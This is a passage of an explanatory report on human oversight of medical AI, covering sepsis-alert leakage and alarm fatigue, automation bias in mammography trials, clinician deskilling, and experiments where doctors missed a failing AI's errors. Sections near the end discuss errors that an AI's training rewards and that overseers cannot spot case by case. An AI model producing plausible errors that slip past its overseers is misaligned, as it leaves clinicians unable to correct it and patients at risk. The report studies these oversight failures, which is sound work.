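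Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. One before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after staff began receiving alerts. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the study identified patients by billing codes, and that extra attention to sepsis may have led staff to record more mild cases. Adding mild cases lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

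### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

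Wong and colleagues tested the original and revised models on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The revised model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the revised model's AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.90.

At the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues likewise found little or no loss of accuracy when they discarded scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC for the definition of sepsis used in training fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This fall is hard to interpret because a measure of precision improved. At Michigan, a lactate test was the first order in almost half of sepsis cases, so the revised model may still benefit from doctors'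 earliest suspicions.

Epic has probably reduced the leakage a great deal, but the label still depends on doctors' decisions. The revised model learns from the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines organ dysfunction with suspected infection. In practice, researchers count an infection as suspected only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an untreated patient cannot count as a case.

The label may also put the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner in a sepsis survey than on a ward. Still, a model that warns three hours before the Sepsis-3 onset could be warning four hours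 after these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

False alerts remain very common. When Wong and colleagues set each hospital's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. With repeated alerts included, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

The ratio of false to true alerts depends heavily on the method of counting. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model at three Boston-area hospitals without retraining it or showing staff the scores. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they assessed the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what staff would experience.

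Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it appears, which reduces interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and muting then hides the true alert that follows.

### How clinicians respond to many alerts

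Alarm fatigue is oversight fatigue caused by too many alerts. Much of the hospital evidence comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts across 23 studies in the review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. In the same review, assessors judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 drug alerts and found only 28 (7%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose the drugs because doctors often override their alerts, so the share among all alerts may be higher.

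Doctors also seem to consider how ill the patient is. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. But many of the overrides for the sickest patients could still have been mistakes.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied what makes clinicians less responsive. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders recommending care such as vaccinations and cancer screening to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The median clinician accepted 19% of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would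 accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more.

Acceptance was also lower when more reminders were repeats, by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. Alarm fatigue therefore seems to differ from the decline in Mackworth's experiments, where people became less responsive because they had been watching for longer. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another rather than changing the number of reminders, so other differences between the clinicians could explain part of the result.

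A clinician may also ignore alerts without being tired of them. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

### What happens to true sepsis alerts

Ochsner Health used Epic's model at 14 sites, mostly in Louisiana, and recorded what staff did after an alert. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how a nurse answered three questions about whether the patient showed signs of infection and organ dysfunction. If all three answers were yes, the software prompted the nurse to start a sepsis protocol.

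Over six months staff began 1,959 screenings, and 237 patients had three yes answers, which confirmed the alert. Staff started the protocol for only 39 of the 237. For 182 of the others, they recorded that appropriate treatment was already under way, so those alerts were probably correct but redundant.

The Ochsner figures do not measure how many true alerts staff dismissed. If a nurse wrongly answered no to one of the questions, the patient would not be among the 237, and the software would suppress further alerts for 24 hours.

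In a children's intensive care unit at Michigan that used a different screening system, alerts appeared more than twice as often as desirable and often after bedside staff had already identified sepsis, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. Routine respiratory treatments triggered about 15% of the alerts.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. Some staff ignored alarms that could indicate a patient was deteriorating, and some deliberately switched alarms off because earlier experience had shown that the volume was unsustainable.

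### An alert that most clinicians reviewed

Clinicians paid much more attention to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which predicts sepsis from changes in a patient's data over time. Over two years at five hospitals it generated 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters, or about 7 per 100, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of all alerts, and for 73% of all alerts they did so within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and the system flagged 82% of sepsis cases.

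These figures are not directly comparable with Michigan's 12%, because clinicians used their own judgment to assess the TREWS alerts, while Singh's team applied formal criteria. But the design of TREWS may well have helped. It takes account of chronic conditions that resemble sepsis, and after feedback from clinicians, one hospital's version waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Waiting loses some warning time but makes the alerts easier to believe.

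Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom TREWS generated an alert before antibiotics began, according to a Physician's Weekly summary of their *Nature Medicine* paper. After statistical adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had in-hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

Limiting the comparison to alerts that came before antibiotics sensibly excluded many cases where the doctor was already treating sepsis. But nobody assigned patients at random to a prompt or slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed the most typical cases quickly and taken longer over patients with several illnesses, who were more likely to die anyway. A well-staffed ward may also answer alerts faster and give better care in other respects.

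All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt confirmation with late or absent confirmation. It is good evidence that prompt confirmation is associated with higher survival, but without a comparison to ordinary care, it cannot show that TREWS itself reduced deaths by 3.3 percentage points.

### Trials of sepsis alerts

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describes two trials in which alerts led to faster treatment.

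The first trial included 598 emergency patients with sepsis at a single centre. For 285 of them, the software displayed a warning in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in this group and 3.0 hours with standard care. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days under standard care. The trial tested the warning and the pharmacist's notification together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The alert may have been harder to overlook because a second person had a clear reason to respond.

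In the second trial, at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% in the control group. The median time was already short in the control group, at 50 minutes, which left little delay for an alert to reduce. It was 46 minutes in the alert group.

Evidence that alerts save lives is weaker. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, an analysis of 36 studies published by the end of 2021, estimated that alerts reduced the risk of death by 29%. Only six were randomised, and the estimate used the other 30 as its starting point. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured patient outcomes. The 2026 tests of Epic's revised model measured how well it predicts sepsis, but not whether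 patients do better with it.

### Ignored alerts and a wrong target

Hospitals may be able to keep doctors from ignoring correct alerts on their screens by repeating alerts less often, setting a better threshold, or also sending the warning to a pharmacist. These changes would not help staff discover that a model predicts doctors' suspicion of sepsis rather than sepsis itself.

That second failure is much harder to notice from the bedside. When an alert follows a doctor's own order for blood cultures, it matches what the doctor already suspects, so the model looks accurate but slightly late. When nobody suspects sepsis, a model that relies on doctors' orders tends to give a low score, so staff have no alert to review. Automation bias adds to the danger because staff may take the absence of an alert as reassurance, much as the students in Skitka's study missed events that their automated aid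 failed to flag.

Measures of alarm fatigue can favour a flawed model. Suppose a hospital judges its alerts by the share that doctors confirm. Alerts for patients already receiving antibiotics will score well, because their doctors already believe they have sepsis. An alert for a patient nobody suspects of having sepsis is more valuable, but a doctor is more likely to dismiss it. A hospital that adjusts its system to raise the confirmation rate could therefore end up with more redundant alerts and fewer useful ones.

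Kamran and colleagues found the problem by comparing the times of scores and doctors' orders across thousands of patients. Hospitals that use the model already record both times. Dutta and colleagues made the same comparison for the revised version while it ran silently, before their hospitals decided whether to show its alerts to staff.

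## AI in breast cancer screening

AI advice is easier to check in breast cancer screening than in sepsis detection, where doctors often disagree about when the illness began. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and cancers that screening misses often come to light later. In an experiment, radiologists followed most of the wrong advice they were given, yet whole screening programmes that use AI find more cancers.

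### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays. They gave each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A screen showed them a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

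| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated two or three correctly on average, and very experienced radiologists five or six. These figures roughly show how often radiologists noticed a wrong suggestion, although a radiologist who rejected the suggestion and then chose another wrong category would count as a failure. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

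The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. If it had been wrong 30% of the time from the beginning, as it was in the next 40 cases, the chance of ten correct suggestions in a row would have been about 3%. Radiologists also read faster as the experiment went on, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). This could reflect growing trust or just practice.

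Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to real clinics. The AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and real systems make far fewer errors. Radiologists in a clinic might correct an even smaller share of errors, because they would have fewer chances to notice that the system was unreliable. But they may also look harder when a patient's health is at stake.

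The experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap probably arose because right advice helped the radiologists. It does not show how well they would have rated the same 12 mammograms alone. In a smaller British study that Sánchez describes, ten screening readers from the National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The drop is large, although the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

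Radiologists may be less easily swayed by AI if they commit to an opinion first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten trainee radiologists rate 223 breasts. Four weeks later, the trainees saw their own ratings again, together with the output of a real AI system. They changed only 9.7% of their ratings, and the share of suspicious breasts they recognised, judged against two experts, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group did a second reading without AI, so some of that improvement may come from looking twice.

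### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

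In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10 (7.2% of the total). The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more, but it hid the marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. They then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

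*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, including interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

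| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers showed that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, as they had set out to do, but they did not show that it was better.

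Radiologists in the trial often overruled the software's strongest warnings. The software flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall all of these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9%, overruling the software about 400 times. This restraint contributed greatly to the trial's success, since false positives hardly rose.

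Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They call this a "beneficial bias" because a low score should make a radiologist less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score should make them less likely to overlook a cancer. This deliberately uses automation bias, which helps when the score is right. But when the system gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and that radiologist has already seen a score suggesting that cancer is unlikely.

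*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that the older version of one commercial model gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Many interval cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening, so the lower figure partly reflects the limits of mammography.

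If the 87.1% figure also held in MASAI, about 1 in 13 of the examinations with two readers would have contained a cancer that screening found, compared with about 1 in 1,100 of the other examinations. Because of the low-prevalence effect, sorting the mammograms this way makes cancers easier to spot in the first group and harder to spot in the second, which contains the cancers the system missed.

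### A large programme in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study of AI in ordinary use. The study covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every examination, and either could choose to use software with AI support.

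The software tagged examinations as "normal" when the AI found them clearly unsuspicious. It also had a "safety net" for examinations the AI found highly suspicious, which alerted radiologists only after they had judged such an examination unsuspicious, so that they could form their own opinion before the AI influenced it.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because the examinations were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists used the AI software for the "normal" examinations and then switched to their old software for the rest, so the two groups of women differed from the start. The adjustment was designed to correct for this. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, cites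 another non-randomised study that also favoured AI support, with 17% more cancers found and 32% fewer false positives.

PRAIM also recorded what happened when radiologists and the AI disagreed. In these cases the AI was checking the radiologists, the reverse of human oversight. Its safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

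Radiologists found far fewer cancers per recall when they overruled the AI's normal tag. The system tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women examined and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven across the whole AI group.

Radiologists may have found fewer cancers in the examinations that the AI tagged as normal than they would have without the tag. They found 20 cancers in the tagged examinations, or about 13 per 100,000. In 107,164 examinations that the AI also classed as normal but that radiologists read with other software, they found 25, or about 23 per 100,000. A tag that made radiologists less careful would have this effect, and their median reading time for tagged examinations was only 16 seconds. But chance could explain much of a difference between 20 and 25 cancers, and the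 radiologists' choice of software could explain some of it too. Radiologists also recalled a slightly larger share of these women when they saw the tag (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they were accepting the AI's classification without checking it.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Screening in the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, rather than the actual 17.6%, and would have recalled 15% fewer women. Human oversight of these examinations, which made up more than half the total, therefore made very little difference to the overall result.

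### How a good average can hide poor correction

The MASAI trial measured how many cancers radiologists and AI found together, whereas the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists corrected the AI when it was wrong. The number of cancers found can rise even if radiologists correct a smaller share of the AI's errors.

Let a be the share of cancers that the AI flags, h the share of flagged cancers that radiologists recall, and m the share of unflagged cancers that they find anyway. The sensitivity of the whole arrangement is

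S = ah + (1 − a)m.

Only m describes how well radiologists correct the AI's misses. If the AI is good, 1 − a is small, so m has little effect on the total. In an invented example, the AI flags 90 of 100 cancers.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cancers that the AI flags | 67 | 78 |
| 10 cancers that the AI misses | 7 | 4 |
| All 100 cancers | 74 | 82 |

The radiologists find eight more cancers in total, even though they catch only 40% of the cancers the AI misses, down from 70%. The drop is about as large as in the British study. The total in the last row justifies using the AI, but a hospital would be wrong to conclude from it that its radiologists reliably catch the AI's mistakes.

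This matters most if the AI gets worse. Suppose a clinic buys a new X-ray machine and the AI now flags only 60 of the 100 cancers. If h and m stay the same, radiologists using the AI would find 52 of the 60 flagged cancers and 16 of the other 40, or 68 in total. They would have found more working alone. A trial before the change would not have revealed this, because it would have tested the radiologists mostly on cases where the AI was right.

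If radiologists don't see the AI's results until they have given their own opinion, those results cannot make them less vigilant during the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this approach in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, where radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had selected them. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The gain is smaller than in MASAI, though the studies used different software.

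### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Even a perfect m would not protect women if the AI were trained to detect the wrong thing. The developers of the PRAIM system trained it on images labelled normal, benign or malignant, based on radiology reports, biopsies and later screening results. Screening aims to prevent death and serious illness from breast cancer. Malignancy is a good proxy for this, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery.

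When an AI finds a cancer that would never have caused harm, it has done what its developers trained it to do. The radiologist sees a suspicious spot, the biopsy confirms cancer, and everyone involved has reason to think the system worked. This overdiagnosis would be an error that the AI's training rewarded, and no overseer could recognise it from the individual case. Radiologists working without AI also cause overdiagnosis, so what matters is whether AI adds to it.

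PRAIM gives some cause for concern. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 ductal carcinomas in situ per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. These are early cancers that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some never will. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and was not statistically significant. MASAI is more reassuring. Most of its 76 additional cancers were invasive, and both groups had three of the least aggressive in situ cancers.

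Sensitivity is a poor guide here because detecting harmless cancers raises it. If none of MASAI's 76 additional cancers would ever have caused symptoms and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. The number of interval cancers is a better measure, since finding dangerous cancers early should leave fewer to appear later. The AI group had 11 fewer, which leaves 65 of the additional cancers to explain. Some of these were probably cancers that the next screening would have found, and others may have been harmless. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths, as Sánchez notes, so its results do not show how many of each there were.

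### Loss of skill

Radiologists can correct an AI's mistakes only if they can read mammograms well themselves, and working with AI may weaken that ability. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works.

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether it was switched on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before the software's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma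 in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The Hospitalist reports that the researchers believe the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges caution about blaming AI alone.

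The fall in adenoma detection may have causes other than the doctors' dependence on AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have missed more adenomas, and the new patients may have had fewer. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, which would be surprising if dependence on AI were the whole explanation.

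The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall. Their rate had been unusually high, at 37.5%, and fell to 22.4%, the same as the men's. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

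| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period.

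These results do not contradict the Polish study, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore be a temporary lapse in attention that ends once the AI is removed. That would be reassuring for doctors but of limited use to a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because its overseers have to catch errors while using it.

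A temporary lapse could also distort trials. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors do worse without AI because they use it at other times, a trial that compares their work with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. This could have happened in MASAI, because the same radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for, but nobody has shown that it did.

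The longer-term risk is that doctors never learn to work alone. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but they did no better afterwards than before, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions had more than 15 years of experience on average, most of it from before such AI was common. A programme that cuts readings by 44% leaves the next generation less practice from which to gain that experience.

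## Doctors working with an unreliable AI assistant

Breast screening programmes do well with AI partly because the AI is usually right. In an experiment published in November 2026, researchers made an AI assistant steadily worse while doctors were using it. Few of them noticed, and the doctors ended up less accurate than they would have been on their own.

### A failing assistant for heart sounds

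In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each recording came with an answer from an AI system, and participants believed the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

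The researchers had edited the answers so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and then none. For the last ten recordings, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last, where the AI's answer was always wrong. Because each recording had only two possible answers, participants were right in the last block exactly when they disagreed with the AI. They therefore detected 58.3% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

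Half of the participants recorded their own answer by ear before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these unaided answers did not change significantly from block to block, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the answers participants gave with the AI's help.

When asked about the experiment afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. Eighteen reported a decline when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.40 in the first block to 3.03 in the block where every answer was wrong.

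A real assistant would probably not fail this quickly, and a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient as well as listen to a recording. But clinics are busier than a quiet room with good headphones, and a subtler malfunction would be harder to spot.

### Why judging first did not help

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a popular remedy for automation bias. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but it made no overall difference. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer immediately. This gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the researchers had predicted the opposite result. It more strongly supports the conclusion that the remedy is less dependable than its supporters hoped.

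The researchers suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the system did, even though their unaided accuracy stayed steady.

Some arithmetic shows why this would be a reasonable mistake. Suppose a doctor is right a share u of the time without help, the AI is right a share r of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is

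r(1 − u) / [r(1 − u) + (1 − r)u].

The table applies this to an invented doctor who is right 75% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per ten cases | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.7 | 89% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 25% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0% |

A doctor who believes the AI's advertised accuracy should defer to it in nearly nine out of ten disagreements. Once its accuracy has dropped to 60%, deferring is wrong in two out of three disagreements, but the doctor cannot tell this from any single one. The only visible change is that disagreements rise from three in ten cases to four or five, which is hard to notice without keeping count.

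If doctors judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, a hospital can store their first answers and count how often they differ from the AI's. Over a thousand cases, it could see the disagreement rate climb from 27% to 45%, a rise that chance could not explain. The participants had no such count, and the published procedure does not mention telling them which answers had been right.

Tracking how often doctors disagree with an AI would reveal whether it is deteriorating, but probably not whether it has had the wrong target since installation, because the disagreement rate would be steady.

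Having doctors make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice may still work when bad advice is far from their answer, as it was in the sepsis simulation. But a wrong "abnormal" label on a heart recording doesn't look extreme.

### Shared mistakes

Surgeons rejected an even smaller share of an AI's errors. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a newsletter for surgeons, describes an experiment by Morais and colleagues with 19 surgeons and 20 still images from robotic gallbladder operations. Mock AI overlays suggested where to cut. The surgeons rejected 28 of 71 wrong overlays (39.4%) and 23.1% of the correct ones, so they were only 1.7 times as likely to reject a wrong overlay as a correct one.

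Some surgeons might have cut in the same wrong place without any overlay, so the 60.6% may not measure automation bias alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* controlled for this by comparing consultations in which doctors saw the software's suggestions with others in which the software generated suggestions but hid them. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (57%) if they saw it and in 19 of 47 cases (40%) if it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant.

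Much of the apparent deference may therefore have been doctors and software independently making the same mistakes on misleading cases. Eliminating automation bias would not solve this problem for oversight. If the 40% figure is typical, doctors who ignored the software completely would still reach the same wrong diagnosis in two out of five of the cases it got wrong, and would have no reason to object.

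In an online experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgement at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make their effects worse. The 7% is far below the surgeons' 60.6%, at least partly because it counts only mistakes that the AI's advice introduced.

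AI assistance has the same mixed effect on nurses. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten historical patient cases for signs of an approaching emergency. With every combination of AI recommendations and explanations tested, participants did better when the AI was most correct and worse when it was most misleading. The researchers concluded that hospitals should test staff and AI together, including on cases the AI is known to handle badly.

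### Errors that read well

The most realistic of these studies took place in a working pediatric emergency department, where a language model drafted discharge summaries. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 children to a summary drafted by the model or one assembled from a standard template. Of the 117 cases that completed the study, 58 had AI drafts, and doctors edited 48 of these before signing them.

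The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly, so the overall detection rate of 55% does not describe either kind of error. A doctor who has just seen a child will notice a symptom the child never had, but a wrong expansion is easier to miss. For instance, "CP" can stand for chest pain or cerebral palsy, and either would be plausible in a medical record.

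The assessors judged no discrepancy in the final records to be serious, with or without AI, and families understood both kinds of summary equally well. The trial is therefore evidence that doctors' attention was selective, but not that patients were harmed. Doctors edited 83% of the drafts but missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong expansions, so a hospital that judged its oversight by how often doctors edit drafts might think it was working better than it was.

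Both kinds of error can have causes other than a bad target. But reward-driven errors probably resemble the abbreviations more than the invented symptoms, because they also tend to look reasonable one at a time.

Doctors may trust an AI even when they can see results that contradict it. DHInsights describes two experiments, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July 2026, about a fictitious disease. An AI had wrongly sorted patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In the first experiment, it recommended more doses for the supposedly sensitive patients, and the doctors could observe how well the treatment worked. The results did not support the AI's classification, but the doctors still tended to trust it over their own analysis. This error is similar to a badly chosen label because it affects whole groups of patients, and the doctors had the kind of outcome data that should expose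 it.

### Explanations, confidence figures and training

Doctors might recognise a bad AI answer if they could see how the AI had reached it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study, in which hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to MDedge, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received them without.

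Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. In three of the six cases with AI, the researchers used a systematically biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy fell to 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and to 63.9% when explanations were added. The gain of 2.2 percentage points was not statistically significant and would have recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

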